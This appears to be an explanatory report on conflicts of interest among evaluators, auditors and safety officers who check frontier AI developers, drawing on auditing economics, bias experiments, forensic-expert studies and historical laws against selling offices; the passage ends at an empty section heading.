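# Conflicts of Interest When AI Developers Pay Their Own Auditors and Safety Officers

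## Who checks AI developers and who pays them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their own models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release. Outside organisations and other people on the company's staff then check that work, and the company often pays them, picks them or decides what they get to see. Accountants and credit raters have long worked under similar arrangements, and whether someone in that position can judge fairly is an old dispute in both trades. In this report, "overseer" means anyone whose job is to check a developer's safety work, from inside or outside the company.

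### The overseers

Evaluators, the overseers who appear most often in the news, are outside people or organisations that test AI models or a developer's safeguards. They usually give a model questions or tasks and study what it does. Some tests measure ability, for instance at hacking or biology, while others check for bad behaviour such as lying, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Philanthropy and developers both fund this work. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, runs on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, although it makes heavy use of free access to their models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment or as credits for using its models, and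 some decline it.

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer, with some of an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this role because of what ordinary testing misses. Evaluators have usually received a finished model shortly before its public release, but the company may have been using it internally for months, and much of the risk depends on the monitoring and procedures around it. Apollo is itself an evaluator and hopes to do embedded work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes terms from OpenAI's first pilot, which suggest that the access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that who should pay for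 this work is still an open question.

Strictly speaking, an auditor is an outside body that checks a company's claims or practices against a standard and reports a conclusion, though people often use the word more loosely. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish auditing from verification and evaluation. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that built it. An audit draws on both systematically so that other people can rely on the result.

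In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to describe its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal assurance that its findings would affect a release decision. In most industries, the audited company pays its auditor, and AI developers that commission audits would do the same by default.

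An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that a government licenses to certify AI developers against public safety goals. California has passed a law setting standards for such organisations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Licensing lets the government decide whether a verifier is fit to do the job, but the developer would normally still pay the verifier.

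Government testers and safety officers also check developers, but neither bills them for the work. Government testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine models at public expense. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Safety officers are salaried employees of the developer who check or approve its safety decisions. They can examine almost anything, including plans that no outsider hears about. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

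### Conflict of interest, and independence in fact and in appearance

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could sway a judgment someone has a duty to make impartially. A salesman has a private interest in praising his product, but he has no conflict of interest because he has no duty to be impartial. A judge whose brother is a party to her case does have a conflict, even if she rules exactly as any other judge would.

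A person has a conflict of interest when their position could bias their judgment, even if they have not yet decided anything. Pointing out the conflict does not accuse them of dishonesty, though people often hear it that way. Honest people can still be biased, because safety judgments involve many close calls, such as how hard to push a model in testing or how alarming a borderline result is. Someone with a stake in the answer may lean one way on these calls without noticing.

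Auditors distinguish independence in fact, which is actual freedom from influence, from independence in appearance, which is the absence of ties that would make a reasonable observer doubt that freedom. An evaluator who earns half her income from one developer, and would lose it rather than soften a finding, is independent in fact but not in appearance. An unpaid evaluator who has secretly applied for a job at the company because she hopes to work there appears independent until someone learns of the application, but she is not independent in fact.

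The appearance of independence matters as well as the fact, because nobody outside can observe an evaluator's state of mind. An outside check is meant to convince people who cannot inspect the model themselves, and they can judge the evaluator's independence only by its visible ties to the developer.

Evaluators can have ties to AI developers other than fees. Bak-Coleman (2026) describes several in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critique of AEF-1, which is a voluntary standard for outside evaluations from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum. He objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers, that the standard is lenient about family and friends, and that donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI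 Evaluation* (2026), traces how money and staff move between the forum's members, the AI industry and a small circle of charities. Ties like these are good evidence about whether an evaluator appears independent, but much weaker evidence that any particular evaluator softened a finding. Showing that would require comparing what the evaluator found with what it published.

### Five levers

A developer can have five kinds of power over an overseer: to pay them, choose them, dismiss them or not renew their contract, grant them access, and control what is published. A hypothetical example shows how these powers work.

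Suppose a developer called Northgate hires Alder, an eight-person testing firm, to examine a new model for two weeks before release. The fee is $400,000, about a quarter of what Alder earns in a year. Alder's testers get the model to complete a difficult step of a cyberattack in six of 40 attempts. They have to decide whether to call this ability "limited" or "serious" in their report. The evidence would support either word, and Northgate would much prefer "limited".

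The most obvious way Northgate can influence Alder is through payment, since it sets the fee and can offer Alder other work as well. The contract may well state that the fee does not depend on the findings, as OpenAI promises for its own assessors. Alder could then write "serious" in its findings and still collect its $400,000, but the clause would not stop Northgate from hiring someone else next year.

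A developer can influence an audit's result before testing starts by choosing the auditor. Northgate considered three firms and had a fair idea from their published reports of how strict each one was. If it picked the most lenient, the public gets a lenient report even though all three firms are honest and nobody at Alder has felt any pressure. The developer's power to choose can also extend to individual assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's pilot of embedded evaluation, the company in many cases approves each member of the assessing team.

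A developer can also dismiss an evaluator or, more quietly, not renew its contract. Northgate will have another model to test in a few months and can hire a different evaluator without giving a reason. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators talk to her about treading carefully "because we want them to let us back in." Similarly, a developer can fire a safety officer, pass them over for promotion, or eliminate their team in a reorganisation.

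Access determines what an overseer can find. Northgate decides how many days Alder gets, whether Alder may test a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and which engineers will answer questions. Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If Alder then reports that it found no serious problem, readers can't easily tell from that statement whether it searched for two days or two months.

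Finally, if the contract gives Northgate the right to approve Alder's report before publication, Northgate can cut a passage, delay the report until after the release, or block it entirely. Some control is reasonable because a report may contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack. But readers may need those same details to judge the risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to a person with knowledge of past dealings, this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

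A reform can remove one of the five levers and leave the others in place. If a charity paid Alder's fee, Northgate would still choose the firm, control its access, have the power to approve its report and decide whether to invite it back. METR is close to this position. It takes no fees, but it has disclosed, in a report quoted by NPR, that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Government testers aren't paid by developers either, but they also depend on them for access where testing is voluntary. By contrast, a developer ordinarily holds all five levers over its safety officer, who is its employee.

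### Why the client pays

In a client-pays arrangement, the party being checked pays the checker. Such arrangements recur even though they tend to look like an obvious mistake to newcomers.

The first reason is that nobody can examine an unreleased model, or the records of its training, unless the developer lets them. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while third parties may be free of conflicts but often lack the access to assess the risk. To get that access, an outsider has to sign an agreement with the developer, and it is natural for one side to bring up a fee during the negotiations.

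The work is also expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that the lightest audit they would recommend for a leading developer costs about $300,000 to $600,000, that a more thorough one lasting several months costs $1 million or more, and that continuous auditing at the highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Salaries are one reason. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, explains that judging developers' safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for those developers, so METR must compete with the developers for staff while refusing their payments for evaluations.

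AI developers have both the money and a motive to pay for audits. An audit can catch a fault before it causes a costly incident, and it can reassure a large customer or a government buyer. Millions of users would also each gain a little from a good audit of a model, but hardly any of them would gain enough to commission one.

The remaining option is the state, which many people assume will solve the problem. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and its American counterpart has substantially less. They estimate that the specialised workforce across nonprofits and government institutes totals a few hundred people. They think most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts or to match the industry's pace, and they see some merit in not giving one institution all the power over AI oversight.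 But the shortage of public staff is partly a choice. The UK institute is larger than METR or Apollo Research, which suggests that a government willing to spend the money can build a serious testing body.

These reasons explain why the money tends to come from developers, but they don't require each developer to choose its own overseer and pay it directly. The same money could be collected through a common fund or an industry levy.

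### Whether payment has to corrupt

There are good arguments that auditors can be reliable even when the developers they check pay them. An auditor's business depends on its credibility, which it loses if it becomes known for approving anything. For generations, companies have paid independent laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories to test consumer products, and Brundage and colleagues cite these laboratories as evidence that the model can work where buyers avoid products without a trusted mark. Companies also pay security firms to break into their computers, and they want those firms to find every hole. A profession can impose its own duties and revoke the licences of members who breach them, and courts can make negligent auditors pay damages. A paid overseer under all of these restraints might be more reliable than an unpaid one under none of them.

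However, each restraint depends on conditions that may not hold. The first restraint, reputation, works on Alder only if outsiders eventually learn that "limited" was the wrong word. That might take a serious attack, years later, which investigators manage to trace to this model, whereas Northgate will decide on the next contract in three months. Alder also has to protect its reputation both among readers who want rigour and among clients, who may want an easy time and are the only ones who sign contracts.

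The small number of clients makes auditors' conflicts of interest worse. In other fields, auditors treat a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees as a threat to independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could easily stay below that threshold, because there are so few frontier developers. They also warn that competition for contracts from the companies under review can reduce auditing to rubber-stamping through conscious or unconscious bias.

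Professional duty and liability are currently the weaker restraints in AI. The standards are new and mostly voluntary. Contracts are confidential and vary between engagements, so outsiders can rarely tell what an evaluator agreed to do. A court deciding whether an auditor was negligent would ask what a competent auditor would have done, and for frontier AI there is no agreed answer yet.

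## How a paying client can sway an overseer's judgment

A paying client can sway an overseer in two ways. The overseer may knowingly soften a report to avoid losing business, or may sincerely reach the softer conclusion without noticing that the client's wishes influenced it. It matters which is more common, because the threat of a fine can deter someone who is weighing the consequences but has much less effect on someone who believes the report is correct.

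### What an honest report costs

The standard explanation of why an auditor might deliberately shade its judgment comes from two papers that the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo published in 1981. An auditor's first year with a client is expensive because its staff have to learn how the company works. After that, the incumbent has an advantage over rivals, and switching would be costly and disruptive for the client. The incumbent can therefore charge slightly more than the work costs. Economists call the profit an auditor expects from keeping an existing client a quasi-rent.

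A client that can take this profit away has some bargaining power over its auditor. But the auditor also earns quasi-rents from its other clients, and it could lose those if people learn that it cheated for one client. DeAngelo argued that the other clients' business therefore works like a bond against cheating.

An auditor that cared only about money would compare these two risks. It would shade its report whenever

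added chance of losing the client × value of keeping the client > chance of discovery × loss on discovery

Only the *added* chance counts on the left, because the client might leave anyway for reasons that have nothing to do with the report.

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year above cost from a contract it expects to continue indefinitely. Future income is worth less than money today, so at a discount rate of 10 per cent the contract is worth $1 million ÷ 0.10, or $10 million. If an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points (say from 10 to 50 per cent), issuing one costs the auditor $4 million on average. Suppose also that the auditor would lose $50 million if it were caught shading the report in the client's favour. If the chance of being caught is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $2.5 million, so shading the report is more profitable.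 Honesty becomes more profitable once that chance exceeds 8 per cent.

That break-even point depends heavily on both the client's size and the number of other clients the auditor has. The table below is based on the same 40-point figure and on the assumption that the auditor, if discovered, loses all its other clients and nothing else.

| The auditor's clients | Value of the client that wants a soft report | Value of all other clients | Cost of honesty | Break-even chance of discovery |
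|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of equal size | $10 million | $10 million | $4 million | 40% |
| Six of equal size | $10 million | $50 million | $4 million | 8% |
| Twenty-one of equal size | $10 million | $200 million | $4 million | 2% |
| One large, five ordinary | $30 million | $50 million | $12 million | 24% |

A small chance of exposure is enough to keep an auditor with 21 clients honest, but an auditor with two would slant its report unless exposure were quite likely. This is why Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats diversified fee income as the key private incentive for good auditing. The length of the relationship also matters. If the contract in the second row had to end after three years, it would be worth about $2.5 million instead of $10 million. Honesty would then cost the auditor $1 million, and a 2 per cent chance of discovery would be enough to keep it honest.

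Alder, the imaginary testing firm, earns about a quarter of its income from the developer Northgate. If Alder's profits follow its fees, its other clients are together worth three times as much as Northgate, and the break-even chance of discovery is roughly 13 per cent. But Alder's evidence would support either "limited" or "serious", so nobody is likely to prove that "limited" was a lie. In a borderline case like this, the chance of discovery is close to zero, so even a slight fear of losing Northgate is enough to favour "limited".

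The bond can fail for other reasons too. It assumes that clients will leave an auditor whose signature has lost its value. Companies that need investors' trust would leave, but developers who want a lenient audit might stay. The bond also depends on the auditor making a profit. If competition pushes fees down to cost, no single client has much hold over the auditor, but the auditor has little to lose from exposure. Individual partners also make decisions within a large firm, and *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) points out that a partner's career can depend heavily on one account even when the firm's survival doesn't. The first row of the table may be the relevant one for that partner.

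Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite research in which clients became more likely to switch auditors after a critical report, so the threat on the left of the inequality is real. They also describe "low-balling", in which an auditor offers a discount to win a client and expects to earn it back later, and they find some evidence that it makes auditors more willing to go along with the client. They call the research inconclusive on the prediction that large firms resist pressure better, and two of the studies they cite found no effect of firm size. They concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire lowers audit quality. Field studies of auditors' fees haven't settled the matter either.

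### Moral seduction

DeAngelo describes an auditor who knows what an honest report would contain and decides whether to write it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think this describes a minority of cases. They argue that most professionals don't notice the pressures that gradually slant their conclusions, a process they call moral seduction.

One proposed explanation is selective perception. People who have a stake in a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it and to examine opposing evidence more critically when they can't ignore it. An evaluator who would prefer a model to look safe might rerun a test that produced an alarming result, in case something had gone wrong, but accept a comforting result the first time. Each rerun would be easy to justify on technical grounds, but rechecking only the alarming results would bias the evaluation.

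The other part is escalation, which the paper illustrates with four successive audits. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely permit. In the second, the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and objecting would raise the awkward question of why the auditor didn't object before. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up together. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 also destroyed Andersen. At every stage, speaking up would bring a certain and immediate loss, while silence brings only some chance of a larger loss later, and people facing such a choice tend to risk the larger loss.

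Professionals' judgment also depends on whom they have to justify themselves to. An auditor who answers mainly to a client and to a boss with known wishes will tend to come up with reasons for the conclusions that client and boss want. The paper draws on experiments suggesting that people reason more self-critically when they must answer to an audience whose expertise they respect and whose views they can't guess in advance. This suggests that an auditor would be more self-critical when answering to a reviewer with no known preference about the result than to one known to want the product to launch.

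This theory is hard to test against real cases. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, held hearings at which accounting firms pointed out that nobody could name one audit that consulting work had tainted. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues reply that an unconsciously biased auditor would never write an incriminating memo, because there was no corrupt intention to record. That is a fair reply, but an unbiased auditor wouldn't leave such a memo either, so the absence of memos doesn't show whether an auditor was biased.

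In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) reply to Nelson, a critic who, by their account, wanted people to trust the auditing profession and collect more data before reforming it. They thought doing nothing was riskier than reform. The disagreement is partly about who should carry the burden of proof, which data alone can't resolve, but experiments can at least show whether the kind of bias the theory describes exists.

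### Experiments with auditors and hired agents

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes an experiment that started with 139 working auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting problems that the rules didn't clearly settle. The researchers told half of them that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor who was considering buying into the company. The problems were otherwise the same.

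Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for the others. If the role made no difference, a gap that large would appear less than 4 per cent of the time. It amounts to about two extra approvals when five auditors judge five cases each. The effect is modest, but it came from only a few words on a page, with no client to meet and no fee to lose. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard. All of them had recently joined from Arthur Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

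Other results from this experiment give the theory less support. The auditors also gave their own figures for each case, and those hired by the company gave slightly more favourable ones. The paper reports this difference as not statistically significant, with a p-value of .081, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about .046. One of the two numbers must be wrong, so the result is not reliable evidence for or against the theory. The experiment also varied whether auditors worked out their own answer before or after seeing the company's. The order made no significant difference, although the 2006 paper had suggested that people indulge their bias more readily when they only have to approve someone else's proposal.

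The second experiment used real money and 112 members of the public, in groups of four. In each group, one person played the buyer of a fictional company, one played the seller, and the other two were agents who each advised one of them. After reporting to their buyer or seller, the agents privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value, which they were told to make as impartial as possible. They earned a $3 bonus if this estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by a panel of professors.

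Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. Both had the same information and would have earned more by being accurate. Buyers' agents recognized that their role might have biased them but greatly underestimated the effect. When asked, they said it had lowered their estimate by about $0.13 million, but they were $4.2 million below the professors' valuation.

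Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, some received a share of their principal's gains, and some could receive up to $10 of "future business" at the principal's discretion. The agents' private estimates were biased towards the principal under all three schemes, with no significant difference between them. So a flat fee, like the one OpenAI promises its outside assessors, didn't make the agents impartial.

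The study could easily have missed a real effect of pay, because its 56 agents were spread over two roles and three pay schemes, leaving only about nine in each group. The agents' advice to their principals did change with the pay scheme. Only 17 per cent of those hoping for future business simply endorsed the principal's valuation, against about half of the rest. Most of the others in that group wrote suggestions, two thirds of which urged the principal to make a more extreme claim. Overall, about 56 per cent of agents hoping for future business pushed their principal further, compared with 28 per cent of those on a flat fee.

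In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a flat $9 and the experimenters varied how well agents knew their principals. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about hobbies and home towns. Sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Closer acquaintance didn't significantly increase the bias. Agents who never met their principal showed less bias, averaging $1.4 million compared with $3.5 million for the others, but that difference could well be chance in a sample of this size. When the experimenters offered agents a bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, 57 per cent took it, though only 25 per cent were close enough to win.

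These agents' job was to help one side get a good price, which no honest evaluator is meant to do. The paper also raises the possibility that the agents were just trying to stay consistent with what they had already said in public. The lesson therefore applies best to an overseer who also acts as the client's adviser or public advocate, and less to a firm that only tests.

### Forensic experts who believed they had a side

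The best evidence on practising professionals comes from the courts. In American cases about whether to keep a sex offender confined after his sentence, each side can hire a psychologist or psychiatrist to assess the risk that he will offend again. In records from real cases, experts' scores tended to favour the side that hired them. But lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, which could explain the whole pattern. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that studies of this kind can't explain the cause because they aren't true experiments.

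In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. They deceived half into thinking they were working for the prosecution and half into thinking they were working for the defence.

Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the deception worked. The researchers offered experts free training on two common scoring tools if they came back a few weeks later to score files for an out-of-state justice agency. The 118 experts who signed up came from 15 states, and 108 returned. A retired lawyer met them, claimed to represent one side or the other, and spent 15 minutes describing the case from that side's point of view. Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* adds that the supposed attorneys hinted at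 more paid work. Everyone then scored the same three main files from real cases, and some scored a fourth. The pay was $400. Only four of the 108 guessed that the case was invented.

One of the tools was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which relies heavily on the expert's impressions of the offender's character. On all three main files, the prosecution's experts gave an average score about three points higher than the defence's experts did. In ordinary research, two people scoring the same offender differ by no more than two points 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29 per cent of these pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, which should happen in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs if normal error were the only cause. Courts tend to treat a score of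 30 as the danger mark, so six points can matter a great deal.

The gap was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which requires less judgment. On that tool, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than two standard errors higher in 18 to 20 per cent of pairs.

The paper's summary gives effect sizes (*d*) of up to 0.85. *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.85 means that the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80 per cent of the defence experts. This is the study's largest effect, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of every file and both tools. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*, an account from the researchers' own university, says that some experts showed no bias in their scores.

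The experts' experience, specialty and attitude to sex offenders didn't explain the differences. After the study, the researchers sent the participants their results and asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Murrie said in PBS's *Can juries rely on forensic experts?* that "almost nobody thought that it was their problem". According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, surveyed forensic experts named willpower and introspection as ways to correct for bias, but introspection seems to fail here.

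Murrie and colleagues show clearly that taking a side can change professionals' scores even when nobody picked them for their views, but not which part of taking a side causes the change. Both groups received the same $400, so the experiment didn't compare payment with no payment. Most of the effect may have come from the lawyer's talk, the hint of future jobs, or the feeling of belonging to a team. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) still describes the mechanisms as unclear. No group scored the files for a neutral client, so nobody can tell whether the prosecution's experts were too harsh, the defence's too lenient, or both. The experts also never had to defend their scores under cross-examination.

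An AI evaluator doesn't face an opposing evaluator hired by the other side. In court, a judge who sees scores of 24 and 31 from opposing experts learns that something is uncertain. A reader who sees only Alder's rating of "limited" gets no such warning. The smaller gap on the Static-99 suggests that AI evaluators could reduce bias by settling the scoring rules before the results come in. If Alder had written down beforehand that success in more than 10 per cent of attempts counts as "serious", its six successes in 40 attempts, or 15 per cent, would have left it little room to favour its client. But Alder would still have had to choose the threshold, and a client could influence that choice too.

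### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosing an overseer's conflict of interest may not be enough to let readers correct for a bias the overseer can't see. Disclosure is easy and most professions already require some of it, but it backfired in an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from people who had had a better look at it. Some of these advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and they inflated their advice. They inflated it further when the guessers knew about this incentive. The guessers discounted what they heard, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

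The advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected guessers to apply, or because they felt that guessers who had been warned were responsible for being careful. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, who cite the result, add that advice sways people even when they know its author designed it to manipulate them and they are trying to resist. To correct for a bias, readers have to know how large it is, and a disclosure such as "the developer paid for this evaluation" doesn't give them that information.

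Whether disclosure helps seems to depend on the setting, and part of Cain's doctoral dissertation covers the organisational contexts that might ease or worsen its failures. One condition is whether the adviser can avoid the conflict. In 2014, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein reported experiments in which advisers could turn down the arrangement that created the conflict. More of them did so when they knew they would otherwise have to disclose it, apparently because they disliked looking biased. Disclosure worked here by changing which arrangement advisers chose, so readers didn't have to correct for any bias.

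AI evaluators can avoid only some conflicts of interest. METR can refuse developers' money, but it needs access to their unreleased models, so it can warn readers about that dependence but can't remove it. Disclosure would probably help more if it included details of the testing as well as the existence of a fee. For example, readers who know that an evaluator had two weeks, made 40 attempts and succeeded in six can judge the result without relying on the evaluator's description of it. The evaluator needs the right to publish those details, which the developer may hold.

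### From the laboratory to the firm

Because these experiments assigned participants at random, they rule out the possibility that the client picked a sympathetic checker, which is hard to exclude with records from real firms. Together they make a strong case that people's judgments can favour whoever they work for, that this can happen to professionals too, and that people paid to be accurate underestimate their own bias.

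The experiments do not show how large the effect is in a professional firm. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman acknowledge that none of their participants faced punishment for fraud, and they regard this as perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results outside the experiments. In a real audit firm, a second partner may review the file, a regulator may inspect it, and investors may sue. The researchers doubt that these pressures exactly cancel the bias, since the reasons to please a client are immediate and the penalties are distant and uncertain. This argument about incentives seems right, but the experiments did not test it, and the pressures could leave most of the bias in place or only a little.

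Real firms also have pressures that the laboratory lacks. An experiment lasts an hour or an afternoon, so it can't test the four-year slide that the theory of moral seduction describes. The sums are small, and no one's career depends on them. The experimenters also assigned people to clients, so clients couldn't shop around for a lenient checker, and such shopping may be a large part of the problem in credit rating. Laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate the effect in real firms. The only way to find out is to change the rules for working auditors and see what they report, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

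## Laws against buying offices and paying judges by results

Lawmakers reformed officials' pay long before psychologists ran experiments on it. European governments once sold public posts openly, and many judges lived partly on fees from the people whose cases they heard. England banned many of these sales in the sixteenth century, France abolished the sale of offices in 1789, and American legislatures moved most officials from fees to salaries between about 1780 and 1940. Reformers and their opponents argued about which ties between money and office are dangerous, and some of their arguments also apply to people who check AI developers.

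### Offices as property in France

A venal office is a public office that its holder bought. The French Crown sold tens of thousands of them before the Revolution, mostly in the courts. A buyer paid a lump sum and then drew a modest annual salary, much like someone lending to the king at interest. Judges also collected fees, called *épices*, from litigants. When Louis XIV and his successors ran short of money, they created and sold more offices.

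In the seventeenth century, a councillor's seat in the Parlement of Paris, a high court, cost about 100,000 livres. By the mid-eighteenth century the price had halved. The most expensive offices also made their holders nobles, and the rank generally became hereditary after three generations, so many buyers were paying for status as well as income.

An owner could resign his office in favour of a buyer or a son. But if he died within forty days of resigning, the office went back to the Crown and his family lost its investment. In 1604 the Crown offered to waive this rule for anyone who paid an annual tax of one-sixtieth of the office's value. People called the tax the paulette, after Charles Paulet, the financier who first collected it. An owner who kept up the payments could expect his heirs to inherit either the office or its price.

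The National Assembly abolished the sale of offices in August 1789 and agreed to compensate the owners. Families had paid the state for the offices, so taking them without payment would have amounted to defaulting on a loan. The cost of compensation had also hindered earlier reformers, because a king who wanted different judges first had to buy out the old ones.

### The English bans

Parliament wrote in the preamble to the *Sale of Offices Act 1551* that it wanted to prevent corruption and to have posts of justice and trust go only to people fit for them. The Act covered offices concerned with administering justice, handling the king's money, auditing and surveying his lands, running his customs houses and keeping fortified towns and castles. It also covered clerkships in many courts.

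A seller lost his interest in the office, including any right to choose who filled it. The buyer was barred from holding that office, even if he had only promised to pay, and neither side could enforce the deal. But anything the buyer did in office before his removal remained valid. Without that rule, people who had relied on a court's judgment might have learned years later that it was void because the official had bought his post.

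The original ban had large exceptions. As Parliament later recited in the *Sale of Offices Act 1809*, the ban did not apply to inherited offices or to keepers of parks, houses and forests. The chief justices of the two main common-law courts and the judges who travelled on assize could also continue to dispose of the offices they had the right to fill, as they always had. The senior judges who would interpret the ban could therefore profit from clerkships in their own courts.

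Parliament extended the ban in 1809, after a scandal in which the former mistress of the Duke of York, the army's commander, said she had taken money to obtain promotions for officers. The new Act covered Scotland, Ireland and the colonies, and nearly all posts the Crown could fill. It made it a crime to buy or sell an office, take money to recommend a candidate, or run an agency that dealt in vacancies. Anyone who advertised such an agency owed £50 to whoever sued him.

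Parliament again allowed some sales. Army officers could buy commissions at official prices until 1871. A new officeholder could also pay his predecessor an annual sum out of the fees of the office if the document appointing him stated the amount and the reasons for it.

Parliament repealed the 1551 and 1809 Acts on 31 January 2013, as the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had recommended in *Statute Law Repeals* (2012). According to the Scottish Law Commission's *Background to statute law revision*, changes in how the state appoints and recruits officials had gradually made both Acts unnecessary. In other words, selecting officials on merit had come to prevent much of the office-buying that the Acts made a crime.

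A separate law, the *Simony Act 1588*, punished simony, the buying or selling of church offices. In its preamble, Parliament complained that the fittest candidates for places in colleges, schools, hospitals and churches seldom got them if they lacked "Money or Friends". An elector who sold his vote lost his own place, and the institution could fill it as though he had died. Anyone who gave or took money for a parish appointment owed twice the parish's yearly profit. The appointment was void, and the buyer could not hold that parish.

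Parliament also fined anyone who took money to ordain a minister £40. It fined the minister £10 and barred him from holding a church living for seven years. For several of these offences, Parliament gave half the penalty to whoever brought the lawsuit, so private citizens were paid to expose illegal payments for appointments.

### Why legislators and courts objected

One worry was that someone who bought an office would try to recover the money from the public. In 1725 the House of Lords convicted the Earl of Macclesfield, a former Lord Chancellor, of corruption for selling posts as masters in Chancery, and fined him £30,000. The masters held money that litigants had deposited with the court, and some had used it to pay for their posts.

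A clerk who can overcharge the public by £50 a year gains the same £50 whether he paid £1,000 for his post or got it for nothing, so it isn't obvious that the price itself causes the abuse. The price matters more for its effect on who gets the post. If an honest candidate expects to earn £100 a year and a dishonest one £150, the dishonest one can afford to bid more. A buyer who has borrowed the money also has creditors to repay, and may take risks he would otherwise avoid.

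One objection to selling offices is that even an honest buyer may be less fit for the job than a candidate who couldn't afford it.

Legislators and judges also worried that an officeholder would remain in debt to whoever gave him the post. Whether he did depended on the terms, since a buyer who paid in full on the first day owed the seller nothing afterwards. In *Godolphin v Tudor* (1704), an English court allowed an officeholder to take a share of the office's income from his deputy, but not to demand a fixed sum that the deputy owed even in a year when the fees fell short. A deputy who owed a fixed sum would have had to make up any shortfall, most obviously by taking money from the public. Parliament kept an exemption for lawful payments out of fees in the 1809 Act.

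Common-law courts also refused to enforce bargains that no statute covered. In *Blachford v Preston* (1799), the owner of a ship in the East India Company's service had sold command of it without the company's knowledge, and the judges treated the sale as illegal. In *Meguire v. Corwine* (1879), a lawyer had promised half his fees to a man who helped him become special counsel for the United States, and the US Supreme Court refused to enforce the promise. Courts usually refused to help either party, even to recover money already paid. In *Parkinson v College of Ambulance* (1925), a man gave £3,000 to a charity whose secretary had promised him a knighthood. He never got the knighthood, and the court wouldn't order the charity to return his money.

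### The case for selling offices

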